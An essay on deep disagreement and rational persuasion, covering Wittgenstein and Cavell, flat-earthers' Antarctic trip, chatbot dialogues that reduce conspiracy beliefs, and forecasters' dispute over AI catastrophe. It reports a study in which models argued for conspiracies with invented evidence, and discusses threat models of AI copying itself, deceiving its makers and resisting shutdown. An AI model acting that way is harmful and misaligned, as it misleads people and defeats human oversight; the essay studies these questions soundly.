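Most mathematicians considered Wittgenstein's criticism and kept Cantor's theory. He was right that Cantor extended the meaning of "as many as" and did not just discover a fact about its old meaning. But an extension can be a good one, and his criticism is no reason to give up Cantor's theorems. Wisdom puts the matter better when he lists "whether the infinite numbers are numbers" among the questions that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, are requests for judgement.

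A student who comes to see the squares as equal in number to the whole numbers can therefore be rational, although nobody has proved to her that she must see them that way. She can point to what won her over, such as the repainted counters. She can try the idea on a new case and find, to her surprise, that all the fractions can be listed too. She can also find its limits. There are 10 squares among the first 100 numbers and 1,000 among the first million, so a number picked at random from that million has a one in a thousand chance of being a square. Pairing doesn't measure how common squares are, so she might reasonably conclude that it measures one sort of size and that she sometimes needs another.

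### When an arrangement misleads

A clever arrangement can also make people see things that are not there. The Spectator's 1951 review "Philosophical Essays", which covered a collection that included Wisdom's "Gods", complained that his essay lulls the reader "with a siren's song of analogies" until he stops asking sharp questions. Wittgenstein recognized this danger in his 1938 lectures, where he imagined boiling one of his students, Theodore Redpath, down to ashes and then saying that this was all Redpath really was. He said that the remark might have a certain charm but would be misleading. It misleads even if the chemistry is correct, because it invites us to treat the ashes as what matters about a person. Wittgenstein also thought, as Shusterman reports, that many people had accepted the theories of Darwin and Freud on very thin evidence because they liked looking at things in that way.

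Shusterman worries that Wittgenstein has no way of telling good persuasion from bad. In Moore's notes, Wittgenstein compares discussion in aesthetics to discussion in a court, where one hopes that what one says will appeal to the judge. If success were the only standard, a critic could use hypnosis, threats or drugs. We can also recognise a good argument that fails to convince us, so success can't be the only standard. Shusterman replies on Wittgenstein's behalf that critics have to persuade by acceptable means. They work within established practices, chiefly comparison and analysis, which can change over time. This reply works well for critics who share a tradition, but it doesn't help much with the missionary and the rain doctor, who disagreed about which practices to accept.

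The American philosopher Stanley Cavell gives a different answer in his essay "Aesthetic Problems of Modern Philosophy" (1965). He discusses a story that David Hume took from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste the same wine. One says it tastes slightly of leather, the other slightly of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Hume took the key as proof that the two men had good taste, but Cavell thinks a critic has to get the rest of us to taste the iron. The critic's argument is never conclusive, but Cavell sees this as the kind of rationality criticism has, not a lack of it. The critic must be prepared to say "Don't you see?" and have something to show us. Someone who replies to the critic's objections with "Well, I liked it" has retreated from the discussion.

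Cavell is right about wine and poems, where the point is to taste or hear the thing for oneself. But if the question is whether a key is in the barrel, we should empty the barrel. The same applies to Wisdom's garden, because one of the two people says that somebody actually comes there. The arrangement of the flowers might give him a reason to keep watch at night, but seeing the garden as someone's work does not show that it is.

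The philosopher Avner Baz helps to explain why. He says that people who tell others about an aspect are usually not informing them of anything. A woman who tells her brother that the baby looks just like their father hopes he will see it too. He already knows both faces, and if he can't see the likeness, he isn't mistaken about a fact. So when an aspect suddenly strikes us, we have not yet learned anything about who planted the flowers or who the baby's father is. Arrangements mislead most easily when people treat that moment as a discovery.

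Godden and Brenner add that a picture can be deeply rooted in us and still be open to criticism, for example because it stops us from noticing other possibilities. One of their examples is comparing knowledge to a tower, which makes it seem that something at the bottom must rest on itself. Wittgenstein proposed dropping the comparison because it led to puzzles. He did not try to refute it. We can judge his proposal by whether the puzzles go away and whether we lose anything we needed.

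People can criticise a misleading arrangement in the same way, by placing something else beside it. Suppose a newspaper editor fills a page with accurate reports of twelve burglaries that people from one village committed over ten years. Most readers had heard of several of the cases, but they begin to see the villagers as thieves. Then one reader looks up the next village, which is the same size, and finds that its people committed fourteen. She needed a new fact to correct the impression, and found it by asking what the editor had left out. If only the editor can see the records, the other readers may never learn that people from the first village committed fewer burglaries.

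## Flat-earthers shown the midnight sun

Many people who believe that the earth is flat distrust photographs from space because they think NASA fakes them. In December 2024 Will Duffy, a pastor from Colorado, took some flat-earthers to Antarctica to see whether the sun sets there in summer. He called the trip The Final Experiment and hoped it would end the argument about the shape of the earth.

### What each side said the sun would show

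Flat-earthers usually picture the earth as a disc, with the North Pole at the centre and Antarctica as a wall of ice around the rim. The sun circles above the disc, and night falls wherever it is too far away to see. It moves away from every part of the rim once a day, so it should rise and set in Antarctica all year. On a globe, the South Pole tilts towards the sun in December, so the sun should circle the sky there without setting. At Union Glacier, the camp Duffy chose, it should be about 12 degrees above the horizon even at midnight.

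The two accounts also put the sun in different directions. On the flat map, the camp is about 18,800 kilometres from the North Pole and the December sun circles about 12,600 kilometres from it, so from the camp the sun would always be within about 42 degrees of due north. On a globe, it would be due south at midnight.

Duffy invited 24 flat-earthers and 24 people who accept that the earth is round, and four from each side went. Baptist News Global reports that two influential flat-earthers, Dave Weiss and Eric Dubay, turned down the all-expenses-paid trip, although both had claimed over the years that a 24-hour sun in Antarctica would cause problems for their model. Jeran Campanella, who runs a flat-earth YouTube channel, agreed to go and said the trip would be the final experiment unless clouds covered the sky throughout. Lisbeth Acosta said a 24-hour sun would make her reconsider, because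 the current flat-earth model did not account for it.

According to IFLScience, Duffy said he would concede that the earth was flat if the sun did not stay visible for 24 hours. The offer was fair-minded, but he would have been unwise to keep his word. If the sun had set, he would have had better reason to suspect that the pilot had taken them to the wrong place than to reject everything people have learned from eclipses, long flights and the southern stars.

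### What the travellers conceded

The sun did not set. Campanella said, "Sometimes you are wrong in life", and accepted that the sun circles the southern continent, as the other side had predicted. He also said that the map with the North Pole at its centre no longer worked for him, but that somebody else might find a way to save it. Upworthy reported that he had admitted the earth was round, but he did not go that far at the camp. A month later he told a Denver newspaper that he would step away from the flat-earth community.

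Austin Whitsitt, another flat-earth YouTuber, also admitted he had been wrong about the sun. He assured viewers that the group really was in Antarctica, saying they had checked several compasses during the flight and had travelled south, or nearly south, for four hours. But he did not think the sun disproved a flat earth or proved a globe. He called it "a singular data point" and said he had seen a physical demonstration that might explain it. Acosta agreed that a 24-hour sun did not prove the globe.

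Whitsitt was right about the logic, because nobody can predict the sun's path just from the claim that the earth is flat. A flat-earther also needs a map, a route for the sun and some account of how far its light travels. When the prediction fails, he can give up one of these and still believe the earth is flat.

However, he also has to explain flight times. On the same map, Santiago and Sydney are about 25,700 kilometres apart, so the airliners that fly between them in about thirteen hours would have to travel at more than twice their normal speed. A map with the South Pole at the centre would solve both problems, but then the sun would have to set every night in northern Norway in June, when it actually stays up. The globe accounts for all of these observations without any changes.

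### How people at home explained it away

Duffy had tried to answer objections in advance. When people told him any famous flat-earther who went must be a "shill" secretly working for the other side, he brought Acosta, who was less well known. When they said he would show a recording made somewhere else, he took satellite equipment, broadcast live and replied to viewers' comments. Someone suggested that the authorities had manipulated Antarctica's time zones, so the group repeated the observation when it was midnight in Ushuaia, Argentina. They also checked the positions of sunspots, in case NASA had created a false sun.

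Some viewers then said the broadcast was computer-generated and told the travellers to throw snow to prove they were there. The blog post *another flat earth thingy* (Mapping as Process, 2024) reports that some people dismissed Duffy as a shill, and that one flat-earther made a video claiming the group had gone to a fake Antarctica. An Alabama pastor suggested in a sermon that Satan might have made a fireball to imitate the sun.

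A person who trusts only her own eyes could reasonably refuse to accept a video, but she would then be undecided about the Antarctic sun. Many people were instead sure that the travellers were lying, which they had not seen either. They had presumably learned much of what they believed from videos, including Campanella's. So although they may have thought they accepted only what they could see, they trusted or rejected reports according to whether the reports supported a flat earth.

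### Wee's theory of deep disagreement

The philosopher Lee McIntyre attended a flat-earth convention and reported in 2019 that believers relied heavily on what they had observed in person, sometimes with fairly crude tools. He concluded that their evidence was bad, but also that they "weren't reasoning about evidence in a scientific way". Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, cites this report to support his view that people in a deep disagreement differ about what good reasoning is, and not just about which facts to reason from.

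Wee calls a concept basic if people cannot do without it in some large area of reasoning, as with evidence or fairness. Everyone who has such a concept understands it through certain central examples, which he calls its paradigm. In a deep disagreement, two people's paradigms of a basic concept differ so much that neither can correct the other by the other's standards. Wee thinks they really disagree, and are not talking about different things, because each can still recognise that the other is talking about evidence, or about fairness.

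His main example is a dispute over vaccines and autism. Parents sometimes first notice signs of autism in a child shortly after a vaccination. An inexperienced researcher might find such cases unsettling but would let more experienced colleagues correct her. A sceptic treats them as her central example of evidence and asks, "If this is not evidence, then what is?" When a scientist shows her that autism is no more common among vaccinated children, she concludes that the statistics must be missing something. Perhaps there are unknown biological factors, or doctors fail to report cases, or scientists are covering them up.

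A made-up example shows why the scientist is not impressed. Suppose a million children are vaccinated at thirteen months, and the parents of 20,000 of them first notice signs of autism between the child's first and third birthdays. If those dates are spread evenly over the two years, about 830 families will notice the signs in the month after the vaccination, even if it has no effect. All of these families may be describing what happened accurately. To find out whether the vaccine caused anything, someone has to compare how often vaccinated and unvaccinated children first show signs at that age.

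The sceptic can follow this calculation and still think her own child was different. Wee says that a good scientist should take reports like hers seriously at first, and then weigh them by how rigorously they were collected. He contrasts her with two scientists who disagree about how much weight doctors should give to individual cases and to large trials, and who can argue about it in the ordinary way. The sceptic rules out statistical evidence about vaccines altogether, and Wee takes this as a sign of a deep disagreement.

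Her concept of evidence might still overlap a great deal with the scientist's, since she may accept statistics about other subjects. Duffy met a similar partial overlap when he promoted his trip on a programme by Answers in Genesis, which teaches that the universe is around 6,000 years old. Baptist News Global reports that the hosts laughed at flat-earthers for taking the Bible too literally and lacking a scientific model.

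According to Wee, nobody can prove that a basic concept is the right one, because anyone who offered evidence for a concept of evidence would already be using one. He therefore criticises Pritchard's theory, which implies that a flat-earther is mostly ignorant of related facts, such as how eclipses and satellite navigation work, and might give up her belief as she learned them. Wee grants that ignorance plays some part, but he thinks even very good evidence may not change the mind of a person who reasons differently.

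### Extraordinary means

Wee nevertheless believes that people can resolve deep disagreements rationally, by what he calls "extraordinary means". A person has to encounter one or more situations that make her realise her concept is inadequate to needs and interests she had neglected or not known about. He imagines a policymaker who understands fairness as equal opportunity and opposes quotas. She may come to see fairness differently after long study of past oppression in her country and many conversations with its victims. A politician who favours quotas might likewise change his mind after repeated questioning by people who are disadvantaged by them.

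Nobody can change their concepts at will. Wee quotes Wittgenstein, who asked whether we can choose a style of painting, such as the Egyptian, at pleasure. People learn their concepts from a community, so they usually change them gradually, as they come to make sense of their lives with different people. Wee considers this rational partly because ordinary disagreements often end the same way. Two politicians who both support quotas may disagree about how quickly to introduce them, and one may change his mind after talking to voters, though no single argument compelled him to.

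The travellers already regarded personal observation as the best evidence, so seeing the midnight sun gave them a reason by their own standards. The need for a new concept therefore does not explain what happened in Antarctica very well. Wee's theory is more useful for explaining why Whitsitt went no further. He seems to have tried to explain each observation separately, without asking which account would have predicted them all. A navigator could not do this for long, because she needs to know how far away Sydney is before she sets out. If Whitsitt had to plan flights, he might find his way of handling evidence inadequate for a purpose of his own, which is the sort of experience Wee has in mind.

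But experience can also teach people worse concepts. Wee himself says that a person who has seen what she takes to be a vaccine's side effects in someone she loves may form her concept of evidence from that. She too has met a situation that made the official view seem inadequate to her needs. Suppose she later sees a neighbour's child become seriously ill with measles and decides to vaccinate. Her decision is right, but she is still relying on a single striking case. So a powerful experience isn't enough to make a change of concept rational. The new concept also has to do better at something she wanted the old one for, and she has to be able to find out whether it does.

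People can often judge between concepts of evidence by testing predictions, and Wee thinks most of us will quickly recognise the sceptic's concept as weaker. He admits that fairness is harder, because nobody can test a concept of it by experiment. He proposes that moral concepts must at least take account of needs that people never have to justify, such as food and shelter. This requirement rules out some concepts of welfare, but it gives his policymaker and his politician little help with quotas, since both can accept it.

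### Three rounds with a chatbot

We cannot learn how often people change their minds from a trip that costs about $35,000 per person. Since the same year, psychologists have studied a much cheaper way of giving believers new facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI language model that the researchers had instructed to change participants' minds, while others talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations lasted about eight minutes.

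The researchers gave the model each person's own evidence so that it could respond to that rather than to a general version of the theory. The Los Angeles Times (2024) describes one participant who thought that Princess Diana was killed so that Prince Charles could remarry. The model replied that he remarried eight years after her death. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of a set of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

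In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among the others. Of those who discussed it, 27 per cent ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The difference had not shrunk two months later. In a second experiment, there was a fall of 12.3 points. Pennycook told the newspaper that it was validating "to know that evidence does matter".

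In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September the researchers added corrected files to that dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The problems do not threaten the main finding. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the average reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch also reports, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

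Later studies have tried to find out why the conversations work. *Just the facts* describes an experiment that varied the conversations in eight ways among 1,297 people, and most variations made little difference to the effect. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and found that arguments tailored to participants' values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) summarise this research in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They identify relevant facts and evidence as the key ingredient, and add that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human expert.

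As expected, the effect was smaller when few facts were available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their theories fell about 7 points more than in a control group that discussed something else. Almost nothing was publicly known about the Trump gunman, so the model relied less on facts and more on questions and advice to wait for evidence. After a second attempt on Trump two months later, people who had talked to the model were less likely than the control group to believe that the truth about that attempt would stay hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, though people who had talked to the model scored slightly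 lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

The most serious challenge comes from an experiment that reversed the method. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. In their first study, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The researchers had removed the model's safeguards, but the standard version was nearly as persuasive. One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their certainty rose to 99 per cent after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the first.

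Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to about 4.6 points and left the fall almost unchanged. Arguments against the theories were also more likely to produce very large changes of mind, and GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. So truth had some advantage, but people could not reliably tell real facts from invented ones during the conversation. Pennycook is right that evidence matters to believers, but false claims that look like evidence can also persuade them.

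### Whether this was ever bedrock

If eight minutes of ordinary facts can weaken a belief, the belief was probably not bedrock. A person at bedrock has no further justification to offer, but participants in the 2024 study had to be able to say what they believed and were then asked for their evidence. For the participant who thought Diana was killed so that Prince Charles could remarry, the date of his wedding was directly relevant. Like the schoolteacher who came to accept the moon landing, these people could change their minds for reasons they already recognised. Psychologists had widely expected such people to ignore facts, so the result supports Hitchcock's warning against deciding too early that someone is beyond argument.

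Nearly three-quarters of the people in the first experiment who discussed their theory with the model still rated it at or above the midpoint, though some of them believed it less firmly than before. We can't tell from an average why some people did not change their minds. They may have been stubborn, needed more than three rounds, or had a reply that the model did not answer. Some may have held the theory as a certainty.

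The strength of a belief is not a good guide either. Among the Republicans, those who most firmly denied the election result moved the most, though they also had the most room to move. A person can also rate a theory about Diana at 100 even if none of their other beliefs depend on it. The researchers came closer to measuring dependence when they asked how important the theory was to a person's understanding of the world. People who gave the highest rating moved by only about 6 points, and the margin of error extended almost to zero. We would expect this if some of them held the theory as a certainty, but also if they had more to lose by changing their minds. Duffy told the radio station 670 KLTT that for most flat-earthers the belief is "inextricably tied to their identity".

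In the 2024 study, people who trusted institutions and AI more were also more likely to be persuaded. A date or statistic is a reason only for someone who trusts whoever recorded it, so a model can do little by citing official records to someone who thinks officials falsify them. In principle, that person could still believe someone she trusts. Many flat-earthers trusted Campanella, who reported what he saw even though he expected them to call him a shill. Some did, which suggests that their trust had depended on his agreeing with them.

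## Forecasters who tried to settle their dispute over AI catastrophe

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a project in which 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence (AI) would destroy humanity argued for eight weeks. They hardly changed their minds, whereas an eight-minute conversation lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a sixth of the scale. Everyone in the project stated their opinion as a probability, and the two sides searched together for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about the main dispute. The project therefore produced figures for how far each side moved and what each side thought would move it, which may help show whether the dispute rests on bedrock.

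### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had tried once before, in a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records of predicting world events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the two sides had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but that neither materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not taken in the case for danger, while others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

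Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe the second attempt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They designed it partly to test these explanations. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years.

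The sceptics prepared by reading essays that argue for taking the danger seriously. The two groups then debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

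Little of even this change came from the debate. The AI model GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the political response as their reason. Only one gave a reason that sounds like the result of an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

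Opponents who work together often report such mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars asked said a joint project with their critics had shifted someone's beliefs, 24 per cent said it had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the result, because each group could list the other's main arguments well. But a reader pointed out an omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group's own list included the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of which are unlikely, and the sceptics left this out when they summarised the case for concern. They did include the claims that AI progress was fast and that controlling advanced AI was a hard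 technical problem. So they had learned the separate claims but may have missed how the concerned group combined them.

### What they thought would change their minds

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and selected the most promising ones for forecasts. Nearly all of these concerned whether a particular event would happen by 2030. For each one, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability they would give to an AI catastrophe if the event happened.

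The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For many pairs of opponents, the answer would make no difference. But for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, it was expected to narrow the gap more than the answer to any other question about the years to 2030.

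Two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael show how little this meant. Blake, a sceptic, gave the catastrophe a 0.2 per cent chance, and Yael, from the concerned group, gave it 22.9 per cent. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22 per cent and Yael to 30.5 per cent, so they would disagree more. If METR didn't find them, Blake would stay at just under 0.2 per cent and Yael would come down to 19.4 per cent. Both thought the second outcome was more likely, so Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow their gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, about 5 per cent.

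Questions on some popular topics were less useful. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate on learning that the American economy had grown by 4 per cent a year until 2030, or that the government had made companies test AI systems before releasing them. Rosenberg and colleagues also compared each question with a hypothetical one whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half of each group, the most useful question on the list was 5 to 10 per cent as useful as the hypothetical one.

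These answers show what people expected to think, and their expectations were not very stable. One question was whether AI would cause two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such incidents was 37 per cent when they had ten minutes to answer and 17 per cent when they had about an hour. The second figure was lower than their starting estimate. One of them said 90 per cent and another said 6. Some may have thought that such incidents would frighten governments into acting while there was still time.

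### When equal responses widen a gap

Two people can respond to evidence in exactly the same way and end up further apart. Suppose, to invent some figures, that Anna thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and Ben thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance. They then learn something that both consider ten times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells each of them to do the same thing:

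new odds = old odds × 10

Anna's odds were 1 to 4, so they become 10 to 4, which is a probability of about 71 per cent. Ben's were 1 to 999 and become 10 to 999, or about 1 per cent. Both have multiplied their odds by ten, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 points to about 70. If more independent evidence of the same strength arrives, the gap grows again and then closes:

| Pieces of evidence | Anna | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
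|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 71.4% | 1.0% | 70.4 |
| 2 | 96.2% | 9.1% | 87.1 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 50.0% | 49.6 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 90.9% | 9.0 |

If the first piece of evidence had pointed the other way with the same strength, Anna would have dropped to 2.4 per cent and Ben to 0.01 per cent, and they would almost have agreed. Blake and Yael's answers follow this pattern, in that a reassuring result would bring them closer together and an alarming one would drive them further apart.

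So a persistent gap does not show that somebody is refusing to listen to reasons. It also does not count against the sceptics that they expected to change their estimates so little. A person who gives the catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance cannot consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because she would then already have reason to give a higher estimate now.

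The example assumes that a single probability can express an opinion about AI well. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions this because most of our uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than chance. Imagine a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is one in six if you count only the known star, and four in six if you count every side that might have one. Similarly, a sceptic may be reporting how much evidence there is for a catastrophe, while a concerned person reports how much room our ignorance leaves for one. If so, their estimates differ partly because they are answering different questions, which they could find out by asking each other.

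### A probability that nothing can move

Under Bayes's rule, evidence cannot resolve a disagreement if one person starts with a probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Someone who gave AI catastrophe a probability of zero would treat each report of a dangerous AI system as a mistake or a hoax, much as people in 1950 would have treated a man who said he had been to the moon. The opinion would work as a certainty, though people did eventually accept that someone had been to the moon.

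The sceptic who came closest to this, under the alias Claire, started with an estimate of 0.0000001 per cent, or one in a billion. Claire would need nine pieces of evidence as strong as Anna and Ben's to reach even odds, and said the estimate would stay the same whether or not leading safety researchers became much less worried. Yet Claire's estimate must have risen at least a thousandfold by the end of the project, when the lowest among the sceptics was 0.0001 per cent. One sceptic's estimate rose only to correct a typing mistake. That sceptic may have been Claire, in which case the original figure was never Claire's real estimate.

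The other sceptics could say what would worry them. Their median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent, if METR found the abilities it was looking for, and to 1.3 per cent after the two deadly incidents. Flew asked religious believers what would have to happen to disprove God's love, and the sceptics could answer the corresponding question about their own view. They thought these events unlikely but did not rule them out.

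### Disagreeing about what counts as evidence

Anna and Ben also agreed on how strong the evidence was. Real opponents may disagree about that, and Bayes's rule does not tell them who is right. One question in the project asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6 per cent, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. One explained, "They seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics would respond more to a change of mind among superforecasters.

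Each group therefore trusted people who reasoned as it did. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people with good judgement would change their minds only if they had found good evidence, and so were not simply following their friends. This is sensible, but it meant neither side could persuade the other by citing its own experts. Livingstone and the rain doctor had the same problem when each quoted what God had told his own people.

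Members of the same camp also disagreed about some evidence. Participants considered what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. Ten would become more worried about catastrophe, eight less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would mean that people could control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both camps were split on this, so it looks like an ordinary disagreement about how to interpret economic growth.

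Rosenberg and colleagues consider the fundamental disagreement to be about how to think about unprecedented events. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. For the concerned group, the starting point was that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They thought it would be surprising if humans kept control over AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

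A participant called Teshi described how this affects the arithmetic. Sceptics ask what would have to go wrong, while concerned people ask what would have to go right. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a catastrophe requires four steps, each with a 20 per cent chance. Multiplying these gives a 0.16 per cent chance of catastrophe. Now suppose that survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90 per cent chance. The chance of survival is then 73 per cent, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both calculations use reasonable-looking numbers and multiply them correctly, yet the results are far apart and close to the two groups' actual estimates.

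People can still give each other reasons here. Someone who multiplies the probabilities for the four steps should consider whether each step becomes more likely once the earlier ones have happened. For example, an AI system that has deceived its makers may be more likely to resist being switched off. Someone who multiplies the probabilities for the three safeguards should consider whether people could recover if one failed. If opponents did this, they would at least be arguing about the same list of events.

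It is harder to say how the forecasters should choose between humanity's long survival and the fate of large mammals as a starting point. They resemble Wisdom's barristers, who compare a careless driver with different earlier drivers, except that the forecasters have no judge and no settled law about which comparison counts. This is the closest the project came to running out of shared reasons. But both sides knew that their own way of reasoning sometimes fails. The concerned group knew that people have often predicted huge changes from technologies that turned out not to matter much, and the sceptics knew that major changes sometimes happen quickly.

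Asking the groups about topics other than AI could show whether they really have different standards. If the concerned group gave as much weight to long theoretical arguments about pandemics or the economy, they would be applying a general standard. If they did so only for AI, they might be making an exception for a conclusion they already believed, as Everett had for his faith, and an opponent could hold them to their usual standard. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among the questions it would like to investigate.

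### Two studies of what experts disagree about

Later researchers have looked for the sources of the disagreement without bringing opponents together. For *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman podcast interviews. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values, and filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic speakers, most of whom had never debated each other.

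On catastrophic risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. Differences in values mattered less than in the podcast's discussions of AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether friendship with a machine was worth having. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as the technology improves, as they have with earlier inventions, while Yampolskiy thinks it is impossible to control a superintelligent system permanently and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

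A disagreement about facts can still be deep if the two sides don't agree on how to test the claim. Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can settle disagreements about causes, whereas disagreements about values call for negotiation. If so, evidence might settle the dispute over AI catastrophe. But the king's belief that the earth began with his birth was a factual claim, and Moore could not simply show him evidence against it. LeCun's view that countermeasures always emerge can be tested on past inventions, but the forecasters, too, were divided over whether those inventions are a good guide to superintelligent AI.

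Comparing optimists with pessimists may also understate how much values matter. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) discuss a different quarrel, between people who worry about AI getting out of control and people who worry about harms it already causes, such as discrimination. They think the two sides disagree partly about how likely uncontrollable AI is. But they find that the sides also differ in their values: one tries to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while the other gives priority to those who are worst off. They warn that there are many more than two camps.

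*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two outlooks. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Safety researchers and academics differed most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that they are was 1.57, and academics' was 3.27.

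The least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Only 37 per cent of the experts overall knew even a little about that idea. Field suggests that better explanations of basic safety concepts would help. This resembles Pritchard's hope that people will change their certainties as they learn more about the surrounding facts.

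A survey cannot show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because worried people also have more reason to learn them. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme. The earlier project is a better test of Field's suggestion. Its sceptics had read about the dangers, questioned experts and spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, but their median estimate rose by 0.02 points. Ignorance therefore can't explain why this group was unconcerned, though it may explain why some experts are.

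### What moved in November 2026

The two camps disagreed more about this century than about the distant future. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human thinking in almost all economically important areas by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome, such as halving the population. The median concerned participant saw a 40 per cent chance. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

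AI has since reached some milestones sooner than the forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that two Chinese companies' systems had achieved perfect scores. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unsigned reference page, says a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to AI test results that had by then occurred.

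On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who worked on the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development considerably. Previously, even the member with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

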